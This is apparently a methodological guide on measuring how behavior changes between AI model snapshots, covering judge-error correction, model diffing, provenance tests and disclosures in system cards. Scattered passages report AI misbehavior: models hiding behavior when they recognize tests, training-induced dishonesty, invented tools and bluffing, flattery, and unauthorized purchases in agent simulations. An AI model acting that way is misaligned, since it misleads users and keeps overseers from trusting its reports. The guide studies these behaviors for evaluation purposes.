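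Correcting both snapshots with one set of error rates can make the problem worse. Using the old snapshot's 5% for both would put the new one's true rate at 15.3% and the rise at 7.1 points, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a shared correction put the wrong one of two small models ahead with high confidence on questions from the MMLU-Pro test. On the biology questions, the judges were much better at grading one model than the other. For example, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

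People therefore have to check the judge's labels from each snapshot separately, and a few dozen checks are not enough. Reliably telling a 5% false-positive rate from a 9% one takes about 630 trait-free responses per snapshot, more than the example contains. Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the interval to 10 points can take about 200 human labels when the judge has a 90% catch rate and a 30% false-positive rate, no matter how many responses the judge scores.

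In a study this small, it is easier to have people read all 120 responses the judge marked, without knowing which snapshot wrote them. They would reject about 18 of the old snapshot's 48 and 32 of the new one's 72, leaving 30 and 40. They should also read a random sample of unmarked responses, in case the judge misses more true cases in one style than the other.

The wording of the judge's instructions needs checking too. Balani and Panda cite a test that asked 14 judge models about the same content in a positive and a negative form. Some judges contradicted themselves as much as 66% of the time.

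### Testing many traits and using public prompts

A tester who checks 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Holm's method, which Huang and Zhang used for their nine main tests, limits the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* results. With 20 traits, if only one result is accepted, its p-value must be 0.0025 or less. The 6-point rise in the example has a p-value of about 0.0024 before any allowance for judge error, so it would only just pass.

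Averaging all the traits into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide a real change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven traits fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. When one trait stands out among several, chance has probably exaggerated its change, so Kaplan wrote new questions about self-interest, measured it again, and found a drop of 12 points.

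Public test prompts create a different problem, because the prompts and good answers to them can enter the training data of a later snapshot. That snapshot may then do better on those prompts while behaving as before on all others. Pairing doesn't correct for this, because the older snapshot could not have been trained on the same material. To check for this effect, the tester can write new prompts of the same kind, keep them private, and run both snapshots on both sets. If the change appears only on the public prompts, contamination is a likely explanation.

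New prompts can still look like a test, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions at about 6 out of 7 for how test-like they seemed. Among the questions about self-interest, the more test-like ones showed about as much change as the others. This is some reassurance that recognizing a test did not distort the measurement of accidental changes, but it does not rule out a model that hides its behavior on purpose.

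### Finding differences that nobody specified

Everything above measures a trait that the tester already suspects. Model diffing looks for differences without naming them in advance. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of doing this. Their LLM-based method, which follows an earlier system called *VibeCheck* (2024), works like this:

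1. Collect a response from each model to the same prompts. They used 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Show a language model both responses to each prompt and ask it to list the differences.
3. Replace the model names with a neutral label and group similar differences. "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" then fall into the same group.
4. Summarize each group as a hypothesis that new responses could contradict, such as "gives shorter answers". Assign it to whichever model most of the entries describe, and discard the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
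5. Test the hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts. A judge sees the two responses in random order and decides which fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis favors.

The alternative uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable pattern in text. The method passes both models' responses through a separate open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds features that respond more often to one model's responses than to the other's. A language model then uses the largest differences to write hypotheses about how the two models' responses differ.

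Both methods need only text from the models under comparison, although the SAE-based one requires the tester to run a large open model. Other approaches need more access:

| Approach | What the tester needs from the two models |
|---|---|
| LLM-based diffing | Text of the responses |
| SAE-based diffing with a separate reader model | Text of the responses |
| Finding the tokens on which the models disagree most | Token probabilities |
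| BehaviorBox | Token probabilities for existing text |
| Comparing internal features directly | Weights |

Kempf and colleagues also tried the method based on token disagreements and found mostly formatting habits. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) describes a method that finds kinds of words and contexts that one model predicts better than another. Even with access to the weights, methods that compare internal features can wrongly identify a feature as belonging to only one of the models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

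### How well model diffing works

Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses by five criteria. Frequency is the share of fresh prompts on which the judge finds the behavior in either response. Accuracy is how often, on those prompts, the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis about greater use of tables applied to about 57 of the 500 prompts and pointed to the right model on 55 of them, so its frequency was 11.4% and its accuracy 96.5%. Three language models rated how interesting each hypothesis was and how abstract it was, on a scale from 1 (a detail of punctuation) to 5 (a general way of behaving). Acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the prompts used to generate them.

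Two of the three comparisons were between an open model and a version of it that researchers had deliberately altered, and the third was between two releases of a Google model.

| Comparison | LLM-based method found | SAE-based method found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, invented facts | Harmful advice in a simplified or overconfident style, aggressive growth strategies |
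| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter and more repetitive answers, invented facts, but not the assumption | Shorter and more repetitive answers, but not the assumption |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable version and September 2025 preview | More tables and headings in the preview | More tables, headings and mathematical notation in the preview |

The two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interest scores overall, though the judge usually accepted more of the LLM-based hypotheses. Those hypotheses were also consistently more abstract, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the other method. For example, the LLM-based method reported that the Gemini preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the other method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The LLM-based method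 is therefore the more natural starting point for studying traits, and it is also simpler to run.

The Gemini comparison is the closest of the three to an outsider's real task, but its results were weaker. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the altered models, but on Gemini it was 63% for the LLM-based method and 72% for the SAE-based one. An unfounded hypothesis would score about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also both the judge and the model that had extracted the differences. The best-supported findings are those Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively.

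The failure on Gemma 2 shows how much the results depend on the prompts. The altered model did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to elicit this assumption. Even on 513 suitable prompts from a larger sample, the altered model assumed a female user no more often than the original did. The judge was also inconsistent, and labeled nearly identical advice "especially for women" as an assumption in one response and as neutral in another. A tester who suspects a particular trait has to write prompts that target it, because a general collection may never reveal it.

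*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal test to this kind of search. A language model proposes one hypothesis for each group of related prompts. Another language model then scores fresh responses one at a time, with their source hidden, for how well they fit the description of each model. The method keeps a hypothesis if the scores separate the two models after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents to generate and test.

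The method was tested on models with known alterations. On prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 hypotheses survived when Llama 3.1 8B was compared with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. None of the 135 survived when Llama 2 7B was compared with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. This is good evidence that the method doesn't find differences that aren't there, but the result depended on the prompts. When the models had to complete factual sentences, 10 of 50 hypotheses survived, mostly about vaguer and less accurate answers.

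A surviving hypothesis helps to tell the models apart, but it can still be partly wrong, because one accurate clause may be enough to distinguish them. It also doesn't establish what caused the difference. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rejected harmful requests more consistently, and Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked this up from DeepSeek's training on human feedback, but their comparison didn't test that explanation.

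Skipping the fresh test is risky. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, examined five methods in which a language model investigates another model and reports patterns on its own judgment. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the researchers tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the patterns were false, depending on the method. They studied patterns within one model, but a search for differences between two snapshots can produce false findings in the same way.

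They reduced the errors by using half of the queries for fresh tests and applying a correction that remains valid when the hypotheses overlap. Each hypothesis has a score that works like the stake in the betting test by Richter and colleagues and grows when new responses support the hypothesis. If the tester allows for 20 hypotheses and wants no more than 10% of the reported patterns to be false on average, a single pattern needs a score of 200, while five patterns can all pass with scores of 40. These changes lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target but also lost 36% of the true discoveries. Their own method, DISCO, bases the required score on the number of hypotheses actually tested instead of the maximum planned, and it found more true patterns with the same number of queries.

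## Reconstructing what changed in training from public records and lineage tests

After measuring a difference between two snapshots, a tester next lists what the developer could have changed between them. This dated record covers pretraining, mid-training, SFT, preference training, capability RL and the deployment layer.

Each entry needs the developer's exact words, the date of publication and one of three labels. "Stated" means the developer has said it about these snapshots. "Inferred" means the tester concluded it from something else, and the entry should give the reasoning. Everything else is "unknown". Most entries will be unknown, but the record should still include them because otherwise the few disclosed changes look like the only ones.

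The tester should also save copies of all the pages, since developers revise them. A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported that, of the data in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, the company had trained the model only on the public training set. In a correction dated November 24, 2025, Anthropic said the training had also included the public test set.

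A model's own account of its training doesn't count as a record, because a model can't observe how its developer trained it.

### What system cards disclose

Current system cards reveal little about the separate stages of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, and its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describe training in almost the same words. Both list public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then mention post-training toward the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how it wants its models to behave. The Opus 4.8 card calls this post-training "substantial", and the Opus 5 card calls it "rigorous". Anthropic could have written the same paragraphs after changing one stage or all of them, so the similar wording is not evidence that any stage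 stayed the same.

These descriptions don't separate SFT from other fine-tuning, or give the number of examples or who wrote them. On preference training, the cards add only that paid workers help with "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5, a disclosure form required by the EU's AI Act, also lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" and states that Anthropic may train on conversations from users who click the feedback buttons or otherwise agree. It doesn't specify how much these preferences counted in training. The form reports amounts of data only in broad bands. Opus 5's text data is in the top band, more than 10 trillion tokens, so the corpus could double without changing the reported band.

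The cards cover reinforcement learning at greater length, because Anthropic reviews the model's behavior during training for problems. For Opus 5, it read summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase, drawn from thousands of training environments. The examples include mathematics problems, coding tasks and a visual puzzle. For Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. These numbers count only what Anthropic reviewed, so they don't show that Opus 5 had more reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that it screened 15% of Opus 5's reinforcement-learning transcripts. If that refers to the same review, the total was about 10 million. The total for Opus 4.8 can't be estimated this way, because its card gives the share only as "a significant fraction".

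The examples rarely show what the training rewarded. In one, the user asked only for an explanation, but the model also fixed a bug. Anthropic notes that this episode received no reward, but one episode can't show how the company usually treats unrequested work.

Occasionally a card names a specific change. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, but found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehavior, and removed it for Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 no longer misbehaved as Opus 4.7 had, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. This is about as useful as public entries get, because it includes a training change, a pair of models and a suspected effect.

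Still, it is easy to read too much into Anthropic's statement about the removed training. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, concluded that Anthropic had improved the model's honesty "at least partly by skipping a specific training procedure", which the article called fine-tuning. But Anthropic made the statement while explaining the results of the business simulation. The tenfold drop in overconfidence between the same two models was measured in a separate test and could have other causes. Anthropic also discussed the removed training as an example of its "training environments", a term that suggests reinforcement learning more than supervised fine-tuning.

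Sometimes the developer doesn't know the cause either. Compared with several recent Claude models, Opus 5 less often voiced suspicions that it was being tested, and Anthropic wrote that "the origins of this change are unclear".

The tester should also check which version of the model a result describes. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, so its findings may not all apply to the snapshot customers received.

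### Release notes, specifications and staff statements

Release notes are good evidence of when a snapshot appeared and what the developer wanted people to notice. They seldom explain how training produced a change, and they may give too little detail even about behavior, as with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

A published behavior specification, such as Claude's constitution, shows what the developer was aiming for. Anthropic calls the constitution "an evolving document" and says it plays a crucial role in training. If its passage on flattery changes between two model snapshots, the tester can record a new target and its date. The tester still won't know which training stage changed, because a company can use the same text to write pretraining documents, SFT examples or instructions for the model that assigns rewards. The company may also have finished training the new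 snapshot before it published the new wording.

Deprecation notices give a snapshot's shutdown date and usually recommend a replacement. For example, when Google redirected gemini-3-pro-preview to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, it showed which model it wanted customers to use next, but not whether the two share a base model.

Developers sometimes disclose how their models are related. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable 5. If the two behave differently, the safeguards are the first explanation to check, and there would be little evidence for a difference in pretraining.

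Staff statements vary more. After the Opus 5 release, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted by Willison, 2026, a programmer who blogs about new models), meaning that instructions hidden in web pages or documents rarely take control of it. The remark supports an entry about behavior but gives no training cause. If an employee names a cause, the tester should consider whether that person worked on the relevant stage. Statements made at release have an advantage over explanations that a company issues after users notice a trait, because nobody wrote them to account for that trait.

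Secondhand summaries can change the meaning of a disclosure. Willison wrote that Opus 5 was better at finding software vulnerabilities but "has deliberately not been trained on how to exploit them". A reader could conclude that Anthropic had trained it to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own statement about what it deliberately did not train on covers cyber tasks in general, not just exploitation.

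### What a disclosed omission rules out

That statement appears in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the launch announcement from July 2026: "we've intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks". The announcement says the same of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 nevertheless did far better than Opus 4.8 on the tests in its system card, and on one of them it nearly matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time:

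| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: share of open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

If the statement is accurate, Anthropic avoided deliberate cyber training, such as hacking exercises, for both models, so a difference in that training can't explain Opus 5's improvement.

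How much this excludes depends on what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. Repairing a memory error in a C program is ordinary software work, but it also teaches much of what an attacker needs to know. The system card is worded slightly more weakly than the announcement. It says that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, so other training data may still have included relevant material.

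Several explanations remain possible:

- Reinforcement learning on programming and debugging taught skills that carry over to finding and exploiting bugs.
- Newer pretraining text included more published exploits and security research.
- Some of the synthetic data came from unreleased Anthropic models, which may have passed on their own skills.
- Opus 5 has a different or larger base model.
- Opus 5 was more willing to attempt the tasks. Anthropic ran the tests with its external safeguards off, but a model can still refuse by itself, and Opus 5 refuses legitimate requests less often than Opus 4.8.

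In the announcement, Anthropic says that the model improved "as a result of becoming more generally capable". In the system card, it says only that this is likely. Neither explanation identifies a training stage, because every stage can contribute to general capability. The results show that Opus 5 is much closer to Mythos 5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The remaining gap may not be due to the missing cyber training, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

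The same caution applies to traits. If a company says it did no training aimed at flattery, its other training could still have made the model more flattering.

### Knowledge cutoffs and shared ancestry

If two snapshots share a base model, any difference between them must come from later training or the deployment layer. If the base model also changed, the difference could come from pretraining or mid-training too, so a tester can't attribute it to post-training without further evidence. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining text can survive identical post-training.

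Developers rarely say whether two snapshots share a base model, but they often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training text ends. Willison gives January 2026 for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The cutoff for Opus 5 is May 2026. A later cutoff is good evidence that the developer trained the model on newer text. The developer could have pretrained a new base model or continued training the old one, so a different cutoff doesn't rule out shared ancestry. One would expect matching cutoffs from a shared base, but a company can also train two base models of different sizes on the same text.

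A model's training data can be newer than its stated cutoff. Anthropic reports that it collected some of the data for Opus 5 as late as July 2026, the month of release and two months after the stated cutoff. Some of this may have been post-training data, so a snapshot that knows about a few events after its cutoff may not have had new pretraining. The tester can check a stated cutoff by turning off web search and asking both snapshots about events from each month around the cutoff. A broad drop in knowledge at the same month in both snapshots is more informative than a few correct answers.

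The EU form has a field for "model dependencies", where a provider names any released model that it modified to make the new one. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" for Opus 5. This is some evidence that Opus 5 is not just Opus 4.8 with more post-training, though both could still come from the same unreleased base model.

### Black-box provenance testing

Researchers have also tried to detect ancestry from outputs alone. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behavior intact, so a fine-tuned model should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

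1. Choose the suspected parent and a set of control models. The controls should resemble the parent in purpose and ability but have no part in the tested model's ancestry.
2. Write random short prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
3. Send each prompt to all the models and record each model's most likely next token.
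4. Calculate the share of prompts on which the tested model and the suspected parent give the same token. Do the same for the tested model and each control.
5. Test whether agreement with the parent is higher than agreement with each control, using Holm's correction for multiple tests. Conclude that the models are related only if the parent beats every control.

Let *μ* be the rate of agreement with the parent, *μ*ᵢ the rate with control *i*, *T* the number of prompts and *p* the average of the two rates. The standard test statistic is

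*z* = (*μ* − *μ*ᵢ)/√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*)

Suppose the tested model agrees with the suspected parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 34%. Then *z* is 4.8, far above the 1.64 needed for significance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 open models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (recall).

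Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. In the example, an agreement rate of 37% with the parent would give a *z* of 1.4 with 1,000 prompts but 2.4 with 3,000. Similar training data can produce a difference that small without any shared ancestry, and a larger test is more likely to detect it, resulting in a false positive.

The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the set of larger models and below 10% on the more varied set of smaller ones. A coding model, for example, will seem closely related to any other coding model if all the controls are general-purpose.

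### Stemma

A different chat format or system prompt can change an answer's wording without changing its meaning. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions and looking for inherited mistakes. Unrelated models often agree on a correct answer but are less likely to choose the same unusual wrong one.

Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of academic knowledge, and asks the source model each one with the options in several orders. It keeps questions on which the source picks the same wrong answer in most orders and by a clear margin, and drops those on which an unrelated model usually makes the same mistake. The 40 best questions become the source's fingerprint. Stemma then asks the suspect model these questions in all four option orders, and the score is the share of the 160 responses that repeat the source's mistakes.

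In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its base model's choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 96.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of the related ones.

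They also retested the earlier method of Nikolić and colleagues, which scored 98.8% when every model received plain text to continue, slightly better than Stemma's 96.5%. It scored 55.6%, barely better than guessing, when each model used its recommended format, which was a chat template for most suspects.

Stemma needs only text from the suspect model, but it builds the fingerprint from the source model's logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. The developer of an open model can therefore use Stemma to check whether a commercial service is a copy of that model. Someone comparing two closed snapshots generally can't get the logits of either.

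### Why these results may not carry over to closed snapshots

A tester could try to replace the logits with repeated answers from the older snapshot, but the published accuracy doesn't apply to that version of the method. The questions would also need to be harder, because a frontier model gets few MMLU questions wrong. Some of its apparent mistakes will come from errors in the answer key, and other strong models will appear to make those mistakes too.

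Good controls are even harder to find. The ideal control for two successive Claude models would be another Claude model with similar ability and the same kind of post-training but a different base. Outsiders don't know which models qualify. If they use other companies' models instead, two Claude models may look related just because Anthropic reused its data, examples or preferred style. Zhang and colleagues included three Qwen base models as difficult cases, so Stemma can sometimes separate models from one developer. But those three differed in size or generation, and two successive flagship models may be more alike.

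The amount of later training is another problem. Many of the open models in these studies had only been merged, compressed or lightly fine-tuned. A commercial model may go through millions of episodes of reinforcement learning, which could erase enough of the inherited behavior to hide a real relationship. Even a correct positive result would show only that two snapshots are related. Stemma counts a base model, its SFT version and its final version as one family, and doesn't identify the stage at which two of them diverged.

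A provenance test on two closed snapshots can at most justify an entry labeled "inferred". It is most useful when it agrees with independent evidence, such as matching cutoffs.

### A sample record

This record covers the change from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The cutoffs and the new message format come from Willison's notes on the release, the hosting entry from Microsoft's model catalog, and the removed training from Anthropic's system card of May 28, 2026. A tester who found that Opus 4.8 flattered users less could point to one documented training change, but would have no basis yet for attributing the difference to that change rather than to an unknown one.

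| What could have changed | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | January 2026 for both models | Stated |
| Base model | Possibly the same, because the cutoffs match | Inferred, on weak evidence |
| Pretraining and mid-training | Any change in the sources, amounts or mixture of text | Unknown |
| SFT | Any change in the examples or their writers | Unknown |
| Preference training | Any change in the raters, their instructions or the weight of their choices | Unknown |
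| Training on business skills and adversarial agents | Present for Opus 4.7, absent for Opus 4.8 | Stated |
| Stage of that training | Probably reinforcement learning, because the card discusses it as a training environment | Inferred |
| Other reinforcement learning | Any change in tasks, rewards or length | Unknown |
| Message format | Opus 4.8 accepts new system instructions in the middle of a conversation | Stated |
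| Training for that format | Probably some post-training examples that use it | Inferred |
| Hosting | Microsoft offers Opus 4.8 on both Anthropic's and its own infrastructure, with different features | Stated |

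## Choosing comparisons that separate one training stage from another

A record like this one leaves several possible causes, and a tester cannot undo any of them in a closed model. The tester can instead compare models, settings or prompts that differ more in one possible cause than in the others, and check whether the trait differs in the same way.

Several of these comparisons involve reasoning models, which developers train, largely through capability RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. A plain model is one without that training. In this section, siblings are a plain model and a reasoning model that the same developer released at about the same time.

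| Possible cause | What it predicts | Comparison that tests it | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | The trait changes in every model built on that base, with reasoning on or off and under many personas | Both siblings, before and after the new base | SFT and preference training, which usually change at the same time |
| SFT | New habits and stock phrases, strongest in ordinary assistant conversations | Consecutive snapshots, with the default persona and with an assigned one | Preference training, which shapes the same persona |
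| Preference training | A larger change where raters would like the trait, such as praise for the user's own work | The same request with and without something at stake for the user | SFT examples with the same habit |
| Capability RL | A larger change in the reasoning model than in its plain sibling, often largest on tasks with checkable answers | Siblings over time, and prompts that resemble or depart from such tasks | The reasoning model's own SFT data, and the difficulty of the prompts |
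| Deployment layer | The change comes and goes with the system prompt, tools or app | One snapshot with these settings varied | Hidden instructions and filters that the tester can't remove |

The predictions overlap, so the most useful comparison is one on which two explanations disagree.

Capability RL can raise or lower honesty depending on its rewards, so the table predicts only where a change should be largest, not its direction. Knowing the average reward isn't enough to predict the direction either. In one logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov gave two sets of training runs the same average reward at the start. In one set, the model received the reward only when a checker accepted its evidence. In the other, it received the reward at random. All four runs with the checker ended 68–85% honest, while all four with random rewards collapsed into bluffing.

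### Consecutive snapshots and siblings

Comparing consecutive snapshots can show that a trait changed but not which training stage was responsible, since any stage could have changed between them. Developers occasionally describe a pair with fewer differences. In the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) says the launched version used the same base model as a near-final checkpoint, with small post-training improvements. A difference in behavior between those two would have pointed to post-training, but outsiders could use the near-final checkpoint only in safety tests and a jailbreaking contest.

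Siblings can share more of their history, especially if there is evidence of a common base model. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared open siblings on 296 requests that each needed a particular tool, such as a clock to give the current time. In one version of the test, the model had no tools, so the honest response was to say that it couldn't help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool or its output on 34.8% of requests, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, did so on 74.3%.

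The second model had no reinforcement learning of its own, so that can't directly explain the gap. DeepSeek made it by SFT on reasoning written by its larger model R1, which did have reinforcement learning. The habit could have come from R1's training and passed through the text, or the SFT could have created it. The two models also have different starting points, because DeepSeek built the second one on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics.

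*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using two tests of factual knowledge. Four reasoning models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning were 0.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than their plain counterparts. Models trained with only one of the two stages mostly did worse than theirs. For example, MiMo-7B-Base scored 45.4% on TriviaQA, while a version trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT scored 15.5%.

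The pairs in that first group differ from one another more than they appear to. Yao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with the finished chat model DeepSeek-V3 because running the shared base model would have cost too much. The developer of one of the GLM models hadn't released its base. They compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with reasoning on and off. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of fabrication, because a model loses the same credit for admitting ignorance as for inventing an answer.

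*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts the results of Yao and colleagues with a study by Li and Ng, which found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT. A tester who finds more fabrication in a closed reasoning model than in its non-reasoning counterpart therefore can't rely on a general rule to identify the training stage responsible.

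### One model with reasoning on and off

Some models let the user switch reasoning off. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off keeps the weights the same, so it shows whether reasoning before the answer affects the trait. It doesn't show which training stage produced the trait.

Yin and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and on. With no tools available, the rate of invented tools was 4.1% with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of only four responses out of 296. When the model had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, turning reasoning on raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, or 61 more responses. Reasoning clearly made a difference in the second case, but the tester would still have to work out whether SFT on worked reasoning or capability RL was responsible.

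A trait that appears equally with reasoning on and off could still come from capability RL, because that training changes the weights the model uses to answer directly, too. The two settings also differ in more than the presence of reasoning. The developer may have trained each on different examples, and the chat template (the hidden formatting around each message) usually changes with the setting.

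With an open model, researchers can also vary reasoning during training. Yin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on tool use in two ways, with the same data and rewards. When the model called tools directly, the rate at which it invented tools rose from 34.8% to 41.4%. When it had to reason first, the rate rose to 90.2%. So reinforcement learning alone had a modest effect, and most of the increase depended on combining it with reasoning. However, the model that reasoned also learned the task better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so some of the gap may exist because training changed that model more.

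### Prompts near and far from the training tasks

If capability RL caused a trait, the trait might be strongest on the kind of task used in that training, such as code that has to pass tests. To check, the tester can write each request in two forms, one that looks like an exercise with a checkable answer and one that looks like casual conversation. The two forms should require the same knowledge, since otherwise a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of training.

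A trait that shows up far from those tasks could still come from capability RL. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on grade-school mathematics, with no tools in the data, and it invented tools more often as training went on. A trait concentrated near the training tasks is better evidence of capability RL, but SFT on similar tasks would produce the same pattern. Outsiders also have to guess what the training tasks were.

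The same approach works for preference training. In the invented short-story example, the tester could present each story once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, changing only that line. Suppose the rate of extravagant praise rose by 19 points for users' own stories and by 3 points for strangers' stories. That would support the explanation that training rewarded pleasing the user, and count against the explanation that the new snapshot has lower standards for fiction. SFT examples written by people who are polite to authors could still be the cause.

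### Persona prompts present and absent

A persona prompt tells the model to respond as a particular character, such as a blunt magazine editor. SFT and preference training mostly shape the model's default assistant character, so a trait from those stages may weaken when the model plays another character, while a trait from the base model is more likely to persist. If the trait disappears when the tester removes a persona prompt that the company supplies, the deployment layer is the likely cause.

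A persona prompt is also an instruction, which can confound the comparison. Telling a model to act as a blunt editor implicitly tells it to stop flattering, and a newer snapshot may follow such instructions better than an older one. The tester can reduce this problem by using several personas that don't mention the trait and including a neutral prompt of the same length.

Instructions can greatly change the apparent difference between two snapshots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models caused harm such as unauthorized purchases in simulated office work. Without special instructions, the rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, a gap of 15.4 points. With a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a gap of 5.0 points.

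Casual versions of this comparison are hard to interpret. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's o3 seemed to fabricate less for him than for other users, and he credited much of this to his custom instructions and style of prompting. Soon afterward, the model gave him invented details about summer camps. He had no matching conversations without the instructions to compare with his own.

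### Difference in differences

A comparison that mixes two causes is still useful if the tester can use a second comparison to estimate the unwanted cause's effect and subtract it. Economists use this method, called difference in differences, to study policies that affect one region but not its neighbor.

Take an invented trait, the rate at which a model claims to have checked something it didn't check. A company updates a plain model and its reasoning sibling at the same time:

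| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Reasoning sibling | 14% | 24% | +10 points |

The plain model's change is an estimate of what the company's other updates would have done to the reasoning model. Subtracting it gives

(24 − 14) − (12 − 10) = 8 points

To see what those 8 points contain, let *R* be the effect of the new capability RL on the reasoning model. Let *C*ᵣ be the effect of everything else that changed in the reasoning model, and *C*ₚ the effect of everything that changed in the plain one. Then

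8 = (*R* + *C*ᵣ) − *C*ₚ = *R* + (*C*ᵣ − *C*ₚ)

The 8 points measure the effect of capability RL only if *C*ᵣ and *C*ₚ are equal. Even then, they measure only the effect of the change in capability RL between the two releases. The subtraction removes the original 4-point gap between the siblings, which may include the effect of earlier capability RL.

For the two terms to be equal, all of the following should hold:

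- The company's shared changes, such as a new base model or new preference data, would have moved both models by the same number of points.
- Only capability RL changed in the reasoning model alone.
- The plain model received no new capability RL, and no training data from the new reasoning model.
- The judge's error rates and the deployment layer didn't change differently for the two models.

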